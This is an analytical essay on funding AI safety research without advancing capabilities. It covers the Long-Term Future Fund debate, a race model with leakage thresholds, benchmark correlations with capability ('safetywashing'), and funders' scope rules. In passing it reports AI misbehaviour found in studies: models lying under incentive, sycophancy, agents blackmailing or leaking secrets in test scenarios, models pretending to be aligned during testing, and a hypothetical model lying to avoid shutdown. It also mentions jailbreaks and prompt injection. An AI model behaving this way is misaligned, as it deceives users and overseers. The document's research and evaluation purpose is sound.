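In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals, was short of money. Linch Zhang (2023), one of its managers, and Caleb Parikh, who led its parent organisation, EA Funds, published an appeal to raise $2.7 million within six months. Open Philanthropy had promised to add two dollars for each dollar from other donors, up to a limit. A reader replied that they would have sent $300,000–400,000 that day if they hadn't worried that AI safety was "actually a front for funding advancement of AI capabilities". The fund hadn't reached the matching limit by mid-September, so the refusal probably also cost it $600,000–800,000 in matching funds.

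Zhang doubted that any effort to improve the long-term future could be more than about 60–70% likely to turn out well, and called advancing capabilities more than safety the most obvious way for the fund to do harm. The fund's managers were more optimistic than many of their critics about alignment research on current kinds of AI system, and Zhang expected this research to have more spillover than other alignment research. Some grantees had gone on to work at Anthropic or DeepMind. Zhang guessed that the fund was more careful about capabilities than most similar funders, but thought that a donor with good judgement who cared only about avoiding spillover could do better alone.

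Zhang compared grants to coins that are slightly more likely to land heads than tails. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the results are independent, the fund has about a 97% chance of doing more good than harm overall. But if all the grants depend on the same belief about AI, they may all fail together if it is wrong, and the chance stays at 60%. The size of the failures also matters, because the expected gain is 20 units and a single grant that did 20 units of harm would wipe out most of it. Zhang thought real grants had both problems to some extent.

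Lawrence Chan, who had recently assessed many of the fund's AI safety applications, was more confident. Chan worked at ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Chan, people working in the name of AI safety who advanced capabilities had nearly always meant to. GPT-3, for example, was not a side effect of alignment research. Chan named one exception, applied work on RLHF. Chan guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as productive in advancing it as research that helps incidentally.

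That guess supports using a tenth for k in the calculation, or less if only part of a project is relevant to capabilities. But Chan had no data behind it, and an average is a poor guide to exceptions such as RLHF. Zhang agreed that technical safety research hadn't caused most of the harm so far, and was thinking more of events such as the founding of DeepMind, whose founders met their first funder through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on AI risk.

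Chan also thought refusing to fund safety researchers could itself advance capabilities. Some people Chan knew were interviewing for capabilities jobs at Anthropic because they wanted secure work close to safety and could find nothing else. If the fund couldn't support safety researchers, more of them would take such jobs. Zhang agreed that this was true while money was scarce, but expected more spillover if the fund had enough money to support less experienced people who were still learning.

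Better records would have helped settle the argument. Zhang admitted that the fund hadn't tracked its harmful grants very well and couldn't list the ten worst with an estimate of the damage. EA Funds was working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants. If even a simple list showed that none of 300 past grants had led to a 1% speed-up, a fund could be about 95% confident that the chance per grant was below 1%. That is far below the break-even point for a $1 million grant, but barely low enough for a $50,000 one. The evidence would be weaker than these figures suggest, because a company may use a grantee's idea without telling anyone.

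The fund's managers have since decided to close it. Their 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF*, attributes the fund's track record mostly to the judgement of particular people. Those people will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through a new joint funding round called Lightcone Commons. The rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new leader. If the old managers don't write down what went wrong, the people running the new fund will have to learn it for themselves.

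### When more money can't make up for leakage

The simple calculation implies that a bigger budget for the same kind of work does proportionally more good. Kapelko (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can do, and a Pigouvian charge makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others. Kapelko proposes an intermediary that arranges deals in which AI laboratories share data or computing power, charges them for the extra danger their faster progress creates, and spends the money on alignment research.

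The proposal builds on Tan's model of a race between two laboratories, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Suppose that being the first to deploy a powerful system costs $10 billion and that the slower laboratory gets a quarter of the system's value. Deployment has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each laboratory $100 billion. Once the system is worth more than $25 billion, each laboratory would rather go first than second, since a catastrophe would hurt it equally either way. But going first only has a positive expected value above $50 billion. Between $25 billion and $50 billion, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both laboratories race despite the expected loss. The range grows with the cost of a catastrophe, and in this example it disappears once the chance of safe deployment reaches 95%.

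Kapelko asks whether alignment research can close this region before the leading laboratory gets there. Some of the money leaks into capabilities and brings that moment closer. In the main version of the model, enough money can win the race only if the leaked share, ρ, is below

ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + L*κ)

The symbols mean the following:

- τ is the number of years of safety research before deployment.
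- Γ is the leading laboratory's distance from the point where it would rush to deploy, measured as the natural logarithm of how many times its value still has to multiply.
- α is how much a unit of money spent on safety raises the rate of safety learning.
- L* is the total safety learning needed to close the region. The chance of safe deployment is then 1 − e^(−L*).
- κ is how much a unit of leaked money raises the growth rate of the laboratory's value.

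With τ = 2, Γ = 1.5, α = 1, L* = 3 and κ = 0.5, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1.5), or 0.67. Here, Γ = 1.5 means the laboratory's value must grow about 4.5-fold, and L* = 3 corresponds to the 95% chance of safe deployment in the earlier example. If leaked money does twice as much for capabilities (κ = 1), the threshold falls to 0.5. Above the threshold, each extra unit of money speeds up capabilities by more than safety research can make up for, so increasing the budget cannot win the race.

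This version is too optimistic because it treats the latest rate of safety learning as if it had applied all along. Kapelko's stricter version adds up learning as it happens. In that version, a hundred times as much money lets researchers finish only about ten times as fast, while the leaked part can speed up capabilities almost a hundredfold once it outweighs everything else. Very large funding therefore backfires at any leakage above zero.

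The table shows how much yearly funding would let safety win, using the same numbers and assuming the laboratory's value would grow at a rate of 0.5 a year without leakage. One unit of funding raises the rate of safety learning by 1 over a year if none of it leaks.

| Share leaked | Funding needed, main version | Funding needed, stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 0.5 | more than 0.7 |
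| 10% | more than 0.6 | between 0.9 and 114 |
| 20% | more than 0.7 | between 1.3 and 19 |
| 30% | more than 0.9 | no amount works |
| 60% | more than 5 | no amount works |
| 70% | no amount works | no amount works |

In the stricter version, no amount of funding works once spillover exceeds about 27%, compared with 67% in the main version.

A funder shouldn't use either threshold to judge real grants, because Kapelko gives ρ two incompatible meanings. Kapelko defines it as a correlation, which shows how closely results on a project's benchmark follow models' general capability. The equations then treat it as a share of money, so a correlation of 0.3 means that 30% of the budget goes to capabilities. But the correlation doesn't measure how much a project contributes to capabilities. Suppose a team writes a test of whether models give honest medical advice, and stronger models score much better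 on it. The correlation might be 0.9, even though the team may have done nothing to make any model stronger. A new training method could have a large effect on capabilities even if its developers tested it only on a benchmark with a correlation of zero. A correlation can also be negative, which is impossible for a share of a budget.

The example also uses a very high value for κ. If one unit of funding is $1 billion, κ = 0.5 means leaking $1 billion a year would double the laboratory's growth rate. But if $100 billion of capabilities spending produces the original growth rate of 0.5, the average billion contributes only 0.005. With that value for κ, the threshold rises to more than 99% in the main version and about 97% in the stricter one. Kapelko's result is therefore alarming only if leaked money does much more for capabilities than ordinary capabilities spending, as it could if it led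 to a rare breakthrough.

Kapelko acknowledges that nobody has yet estimated these quantities, and suggests estimating them from sources such as surveys of researchers and the past effects of alignment funding. Kapelko concludes that a new fund's hardest task may be finding projects that don't also advance capabilities, a problem that raising more money won't solve. This conclusion depends less on the exact numbers.

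### What a funder can do

A funder who fears spillover can decline to fund safety research at all. The best argument for abstaining is that a few disasters could outweigh many modest successes, and funders' records are too poor to rule this out. A donor who abstains at least won't fund another safety technique that, like RLHF, also advances capabilities. This argument is more convincing to someone with another good use for the money, such as global health, than to someone who thinks AI is the most important problem. Another participant in the 2023 exchange listed many ways an alignment grant could backfire, including by preventing a small accident that would have made governments act. The same person still supported alignment research, because if nobody worked on safety, capabilities would almost certainly win the race.

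Funders can keep more of a grant's benefit by choosing work with less spillover. Policy research doesn't usually produce training methods, and independent testing can reveal a danger without showing anyone how to build a stronger model. Soares favours theoretical research on how minds and goal-directed systems work, partly because it needs long, slow thinking that adding many researchers later couldn't replace. Theory could still speed up AI, though. Soares thinks that unusual research is less likely to do so, but would have a larger effect if it did, since fewer people would have had the same idea soon afterwards.

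By the break-even calculation, a funder should give up at most 0.05% of the original $1 million project's benefit to avoid ordinary spillover. If the project has a 1% chance of causing a 1% speed-up, giving up about 5% is worthwhile. At a 10% chance, the funder should accept an alternative that is half as useful. A blanket rule against dual-use topics would usually sacrifice far more benefit than avoiding the spillover is worth, especially if many funders adopted it and their grantees crowded into the few topics left.

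These numbers are the best argument for accepting spillover in most grants, and they support Christiano's view that accidental capabilities gains are usually small. Even these gains speed up only part of AI progress, since much of it comes from more chips and investment. The most reasonable default is to accept ordinary spillover but still look for exceptions, such as a cheaper way to train any large model, because this focuses a grantmaker's limited attention on the few proposals that could do serious harm.

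Some people go further and welcome the overlap. A safety method protects people only if developers use it, and they are much more likely to use it if it also improves their products. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system an "alignment tax". If a method makes a system safer and more useful, the tax is negative, and even a company with no interest in safety has a reason to adopt it. RLHF spread this way, without any law requiring it. An effective safety method that made models slower and less useful might need regulation in every country with a serious AI industry before developers adopted it.

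Better AI systems can also help safety researchers directly, by giving them more realistic things to study and more capable assistants. Soares imagines a capabilities researcher who makes this argument, promises to stop before AI becomes dangerous, and expects many talented people to turn to alignment at that point. Soares replies that little time would be left by then, and that a crowd of newcomers couldn't do decades of conceptual work in a few years. His reply is weaker if alignment mostly needs experiments on advanced systems rather than conceptual work.

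However, the commercial appeal of methods that improve both safety and capabilities is also a reason for a charity not to fund them, since companies would probably develop them anyway. A charity should be more willing to pay when companies would neglect the safety part of the work. For example, a company might develop a method to please customers without testing whether it still works when a model tries to deceive its users.

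Choosing well among these responses depends on knowing which projects have spillover. Gan estimates what this knowledge is worth to a regulator who must set a laboratory's safety budget before knowing how well safety research works. When safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the regulator's uncertainty adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe in the main comparison. When safety work might advance capabilities, the uncertainty can add 5.9 points. Finding out whether there is spillover would eliminate that loss, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. The loss in this model comes from setting the safety budget too low. Spillover offsets some of the delay that a larger budget causes, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could set a larger one.

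## Measuring whether a project advances safety or capabilities

Researchers who look for spillover usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. On some safety benchmarks, scores rise whenever models get stronger, so a developer can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. This is safetywashing, whether or not anyone means to mislead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests how many benchmarks allow this and describes how it happens. According to the paper, people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants have a reason to describe capabilities work in terms that appeal to grantmakers.

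### From benchmark scores to a correlation

The team ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and the same spread. Otherwise, benchmarks with widely scattered scores would have counted for more than the others.

They then used principal component analysis to turn each model's 12 results into a single number, a weighted sum:

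capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The analysis uses the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible while the squares of the weights add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always give more spread. Statisticians call the resulting sum the first principal component. Benchmarks on which the same models tend to do well get large weights, and a benchmark unrelated to the rest gets almost no weight. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored lowest, at −7.56.

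This one number explained 70.8% of the variance in the models' results. In a sample this small, it would have explained perhaps a fifth if the 12 benchmarks were unrelated. A model that did well on one benchmark therefore usually did well on the others, which makes it reasonable to speak of general capability.

The last step was to run the same models on a safety benchmark and check whether they finished in the same order. For this the team used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores and looks only at the ranks:

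ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capabilities, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. The result ranges from 100% when the two orders are identical to −100% when they are exactly reversed.

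Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. They also report that their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 73% among 17 capability benchmarks in its database.

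The 40% cutoff is imprecise because, with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Eight of the 26 are different sizes of a single model, Qwen1.5, so the real uncertainty is even larger.

Ranks also hide the size of the differences. If the best model beats the worst by one point on a safety benchmark, the correlation can be as high as if the gap were 50 points. A reader raised this in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the paper, arguing that nobody can advertise a one-point gain. One of the researchers largely agreed. If scores barely move as models get stronger, a technique aimed at safety will usually stand out.

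### The 2024 results

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. The table shows a selection of benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
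| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| IFEval | It follows simple instructions, such as a word limit | 57.8% |
| RuLES Red Team | It keeps to rules when a user tries to trick it | 16.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
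| WMDP | It lacks knowledge that would help build weapons | −88.6% |

Ren's team included GPQA on its list of safety benchmarks because safety researchers use it to study scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Epoch AI counts it as a capability benchmark.

The IFEval and RuLES rows are the most useful for the foundation considering the instruction-following project. Stronger models were moderately better at simple instructions, but hardly better at keeping to a rule when someone was trying to make them break it. If the applicants tested their method only on word limits and formatting, the foundation would learn little about whether it helps models keep to rules under that pressure, which is the part of the problem that developers are least likely to solve by building bigger models.

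Sometimes the choice of metric decides the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always claims 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better, because the score also rewards being right. A second measure, root mean square calibration error, leaves that part out and gives both models a perfect zero. In Ren's data, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and calibration error had one of only 20.1%. (For calibration the team used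 accuracy on the exam rather than the capabilities score.)

Safety and capability are still related when the correlation between them is strongly negative. On the sycophancy test, stronger models did worse, so the problem was growing. The WMDP correlation is negative almost by definition, because the test consists of questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and models that know more get more of them right. A team could improve its WMDP safety score just by making a model less capable.

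Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure how safety benchmarks relate to general capabilities, because they can't work it out by argument. Their best example is resistance to adversarial inputs. Scores on ANLI, a set of language puzzles chosen because they had fooled earlier models, have a correlation of 81.5% with capabilities. Resistance to an attack that adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request has a correlation of −28.4%. Both count as robustness, and the same arguments for and against studying it apply to both.

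### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. On tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the models' rankings correlated more strongly with their rankings on capability tests than with their rankings on other tests of the same safety concept. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

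One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. It is also often the only measure of bias companies report when they release a model. Ren's team had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting as a safety result scores on the easier half of BBQ, where the text contains the answer.

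Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's scoring method can affect its rankings more than its subject does. Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge gave similar rankings whatever they were meant to measure. Two benchmarks can therefore look related or unrelated for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

Ren's team had noticed that scores on tests of a model's knowledge tended to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of its behavior often didn't. They warned against relying on this distinction without measuring, but most later results fit it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers first gave each model a task with an incentive to state something false, then asked it neutral questions to find out what it consistently held to be true, and counted a contradiction between the two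 as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. A funder who took TruthfulQA as a measure of honesty would have believed that models were becoming more honest as they got bigger.

MASK comes from largely the same group, but others have reported similar gaps. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models use dangerous abilities, and found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. (Ren's team had classed an earlier version of those ratings as an alignment benchmark.) *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, and covers much newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was the most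 capable model by a wide margin, yet it was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found that models that followed instructions better on long computer tasks generally behaved more safely, especially the closed models that companies sell. The paper gives safety tuning as one likely reason. If so, part of the correlation comes from the same companies' separate safety work rather than from capability alone.

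A model can also appear safe because it lacks the skill to cause harm. An agent that gets stuck before it reaches the payment screen can't send money to a fraudster. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separated safety from inability in tests of eight models operating phones. General skill correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.24 with choosing the safe action once the model acted. Benchmarks that count every failed attempt at harm as safe will tend to make weak models look safe, which may partly explain some of the negative correlations in this literature.

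Many of these studies also cover too few models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks for AI agents and repeated their analysis as they added models. In one benchmark, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were safe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. In another test, agents in fictional scenarios had a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. This shrank to −0.16 across 40 models, although the difference could be chance. The correlation in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* is based on eight models, so it deserves the same caution.

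### What the correlation can tell a funder

The correlation describes how scores vary across finished models. It does not measure the effect of any project, which is one reason Kapelko's proposal to treat it as the share of a budget that leaks into capabilities fails. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* explained how safety and capabilities scores can correlate without any direct link. Stronger models usually come out later, when developers have more safety techniques to apply, so both scores rise together. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their newest models, the strongly negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive, even though knowledge of biology would be as dangerous as before. The reader added that researchers could lower a benchmark's correlation on purpose by including more models with heavy safety training.

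Ren's own data support this objection. Among base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, the correlation for human jailbreaks is −79.2%, compared with −31.4% for chat models. Much of the gap probably comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which often includes learning to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers differed considerably in safety even when their capability scores were similar, which also suggests that developers' choices matter.

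Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises a similar question about capability itself. In its data on newer models and benchmarks, the first principal component explains about half of the variance. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. In the first case, a project that raised a safety score correlated with capabilities would probably raise capabilities too, while in the second it might have no effect on them.

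Ren and colleagues accept that the correlations aren't causal and may change. Scores on TruthfulQA, for example, fell as early models grew but rose with later ones, and they think sycophancy may follow the same path. They still recommend that researchers and funders use correlations as a starting point for judging whether a safety problem will persist as models get bigger. If stronger models already avoid misconceptions, companies will reduce the problem further without charitable funding. A grant would then have little additionality, meaning that most of the improvement would have happened without it.

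This is the best use of the correlation, and it requires no assumption about how a grant affects capabilities. It can still mislead when a benchmark's average score hides the dangerous cases. A model might answer 99% of questions truthfully and lie only when someone tries to shut it down. If such cases persist in stronger models, current benchmarks fail to capture them, as Ren and colleagues say of alignment. A foundation that stopped funding truthfulness research because of the 81.2% figure would be assuming that TruthfulQA covers the cases the foundation cares about.

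A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren's data to compare the benchmarks that had shown little correlation with capability, and found that, apart from three jailbreak tests, many of them also had very little correlation with one another. They may measure different aspects of safety, or some may mostly measure noise. The benchmark of recorded actions that Wang and colleagues audited is flawed because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on its main metric, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

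The correlation is directly useful for grants that fund new safety benchmarks, because the team building one can check whether it merely repeats what capability tests already show. Desai and colleagues have released their scores for this purpose, so the team would only need to run some of the same models on the new questions. The whole original study took about 1,050 hours on a high-end AI chip, a small expense compared with most grants.

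### Holding accuracy flat

An older test comes closer to what a funder wants to know because it examines a method instead of a benchmark. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask researchers to measure how much a new method improves a safety metric and how much it changes general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The ideal method improves the safety metric and leaves general capability unchanged.

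Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which is noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. A system trained to recognise animals should flag an X-ray as unfamiliar, not confidently call it a zebra. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image models' ability to detect anomalies against their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. More accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies, so work that improved accuracy would usually improve detection too. But some methods improved detection without substantially improving accuracy, which shows that differential progress is possible even when the two measures are correlated.

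To see how a funder could use such a plot, suppose each extra point of accuracy among existing models comes with an extra half point on anomaly detection.

| Project | Change in accuracy | Change in detection | Detection gain expected from accuracy alone | Extra safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| C | +2 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

Project A has done nothing for safety that ordinary capabilities research wouldn't have done. Projects B and C achieve the same extra safety gain, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer B because C also makes the model more accurate. They reject the argument that safety researchers need to advance capabilities in order to study future dangers, since many neglected problems don't require it and plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities.

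When researchers compare the same model with and without a method, they can attribute the difference to the method. A benchmark's high correlation with capabilities is also less of a problem in such comparisons. Ren and colleagues agree that the Brier score, though misleading across models, may work well for comparing calibration techniques on one model. But they doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons. Early work on the robustness of image models used metrics that corrected for capability, and later work gradually stopped using them.

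Even a careful before-and-after test can miss spillover. Small gains are hard to detect because luck alone can move a score of 70% on a 1,000-question test by almost three points either way. Using the same questions both times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A test can also miss gains in capabilities it doesn't measure. Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern in its data that separates models that are good at acting as agents from those that are good at mathematics and vision, with Anthropic's Claude models standing out at the agent end. A method could therefore leave a model's mathematics score flat while making it a much better coding agent.

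A more serious omission is the computing power needed for training. A method that trained the same model with half the computing power wouldn't change its accuracy, yet few results would do more for capabilities. To catch this, researchers would have to measure accuracy at a fixed amount of training computing power, or report how much each version needed. The test can also miss insights. The research on induction heads that helped to inspire H3 didn't change any model, so there was no accuracy to compare.

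A method that passes the test can still make a product easier to sell. Suppose a project halves the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email to take control of an AI agent. The agent's accuracy on its tasks stays the same, but a bank that had refused to let it read customers' messages might now buy it. No test run on the model alone can detect this effect on sales. A funder would have to ask who wants to buy the improved system and what had been stopping them.

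Many grants produce nothing that a benchmark can test. Ren and colleagues left out several areas of technical safety research, including transparency, because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. A theory of how goal-directed systems behave has no accuracy score, and neither does a proposal for regulating data centres or a fellowship for new researchers. The lack of a score is not evidence for or against spillover. For these grants, a funder has to rely on written arguments, such as answers to a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika designed for researchers who say their work reduces the risk from AI.

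## Writing scope rules and screening proposals

Written arguments about a project's effects usually come from the applicants, who know far more about it than the funder. A team that has worked on a training method for a year knows which companies have asked for the code, which results it left out of the application, and what it will do with the money if the safety part fails. The funder sees a short document. In Open Philanthropy's $40 million *Request for Proposals* (2025), which covered 21 research areas, applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. For a small grant, a fuller plan and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision.

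Reviewers can't learn much from the budget either. Safety and capabilities projects hire people with the same skills, mainly training and testing large models, and rent the same chips. Thinking Machines Lab gives its safety grants as credits for its training service. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can cost as much as training it to be better at mathematics, and an outsider couldn't tell the two apart from the invoices.

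A capabilities team can easily relabel its existing project as safety research to fit a funder's programme. The team may do this in good faith, since someone who works on reasoning may believe that models which reason better will make fewer dangerous mistakes. Relabelling also takes little work. If rewriting an introduction takes a day and brings a 5% chance of a $500,000 grant, that day's work is worth $25,000 on average. More teams will try this when grants are larger and descriptions of what qualifies are vaguer.

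Suppose 100 teams apply to a new programme, 70 with genuine safety projects and 30 with capabilities projects relabelled as safety. A reviewer approves 80% of the genuine projects and 20% of the relabelled ones, or 56 and 6 projects, so about a tenth of the approved projects are relabelled. The next year the funder doubles the size of its grants and word spreads. Again 100 teams apply, but now 70 of them have relabelled projects. At the same approval rates, the reviewer approves 24 genuine projects and 14 relabelled ones, and the relabelled share rises to 37%.

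The funder could respond with stricter reviewing, clearer rules or both.

| Response in the second year | Genuine projects approved | Relabelled projects approved | Relabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 14 | 37% |
| A stricter reviewer, who approves 60% of genuine projects and 5% of relabelled ones | 18 | 3.5 | 16% |
| Clearer rules, which deter half of the relabelled applicants | 24 | 7 | 23% |
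| Both | 18 | 1.8 | 9% |

The stricter reviewer keeps out more relabelled projects but also turns away six good ones. Clearer rules exclude no good projects in this example because they change who applies, although a real rule might also deter some genuine applicants. These rates are invented, and a real funder would struggle to measure its own because it may never learn that a project it approved was relabelled.

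Competition for grants can make the problem worse. UK AISI's Alignment Project funded fewer than one in twelve of its applicants, so it had to choose among many proposals that looked good. Its criteria reward originality, a realistic plan and a strong record, and an excellent capabilities team can do well on all three.

### What the funders' rules exclude

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has come closest to writing spillover into its rules. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023, now closed) planned to spend $20 million over two years, some of it from Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures. NSF refused to consider proposals that would "increase safety primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Under this rule, a project to make a self-driving car's vision more accurate in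 general would have been ineligible, even though it would probably prevent some crashes.

Some readers took this as a ban on research with large spillover. One critic objected that NSF's exclusion was much narrower and covered only projects that make a system safer just by making it more competent. Research that gave a model a better understanding of its own situation might still qualify, and so might a tool for studying models that turned out to help capabilities more than safety.

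The rest of the call supports the critic. NSF invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models and methods for improving performance by changing that logic directly. The second kind is close to what Goodfire now hopes to sell. The instruction-following project would probably have qualified too. Its $800,000 budget equaled the limit for NSF's smaller grants, and the team could have argued that the share of instructions a model follows is a measure of safety.

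NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, perhaps because it funds security research through other programmes. This exclusion is odd for a funder worried about spillover, since resistance to attack is one of the areas where some safety scores have little or no positive correlation with general capability.

The application form may have done more than the exclusion to discourage relabelling. Applicants had to write four labelled sections, on the parts of the system, the safety property and why it mattered, the conditions under which it would hold, and how they would test it. NSF returned without review any application that lacked one of these sections. A capabilities team could still have written them, but it would have needed to change more than the introduction to its proposal. The programme gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in its first year, according to the GRASP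 Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania whose members won two of the grants. NSF's list of funded projects includes one at Harvard to develop deployment methods with mathematical assurances that a system won't stray from its intended behaviour.

Open Philanthropy relied on a list of 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites, set a high bar for three others, and expected to fund some work outside the list. One of the three was the design of more transparent model architectures, where a successful team might also find an architecture that performs better. The other two were conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Their spillover into capabilities is less obvious, so the high bar probably had other reasons too, such as the difficulty of judging the work.

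A list of topics makes relabelling harder because an applicant has to connect the project to a specific problem, such as models that pretend to be aligned during testing. The foundation admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew. This makes the list worse for finding new ideas but better for screening, since evaluators are more likely to recognise a relabelled project in a field they know.

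Some of the listed topics still had clear uses in capabilities research. For one topic, the foundation wanted ways to train a model that is very weak when it answers immediately but much stronger when it writes out a long chain of reasoning. The safety benefit is that people can read the reasoning. But training models to reason at length has also been one of the main ways developers have made them more capable since 2024. A project on this topic could therefore be fully within scope and still have large spillover, and the list included no guidance for evaluators on how to handle such a project.

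The 2025 call has closed. In *Project Tailwind*, one of its newer calls, Coefficient Giving invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives and describes the opportunity as "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Because the call is so open, the foundation has to judge the founders more than the topic.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers projects that address how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they attempt to, or how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Researchers could also propose problems outside the institute's own list. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute encouraged anyone unsure about the scope to apply and let it decide.

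The institute wanted people from fields that had never worked on alignment, and a strict rule might have put off a mathematician with a useful idea. But an open invitation brings in many applications, and the timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. Reviewing more than 800 applications in that time would mean reading about 160 per working day, which leaves little time to consider what else each method could be used for.

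One of UK AISI's criteria may even favour spillover. The institute wanted "actionable" research and asked applicants to consider how their work fits the needs of industry or regulators. It also let companies apply and offered introductions to investors who could help commercialise alignment methods. This should help safety methods reach users, but the methods that companies adopt most readily, like RLHF, often make their products more useful too.

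Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* raises a similar difficulty. The call, which closed in May, sought technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI systems, so that people can deploy them in a trustworthy way. It offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in the other. A method that made a model reliable enough for a hospital to buy would serve this purpose well. Reviewers have to judge whether such a method mainly reduces risk or mainly creates a new market for the developer.

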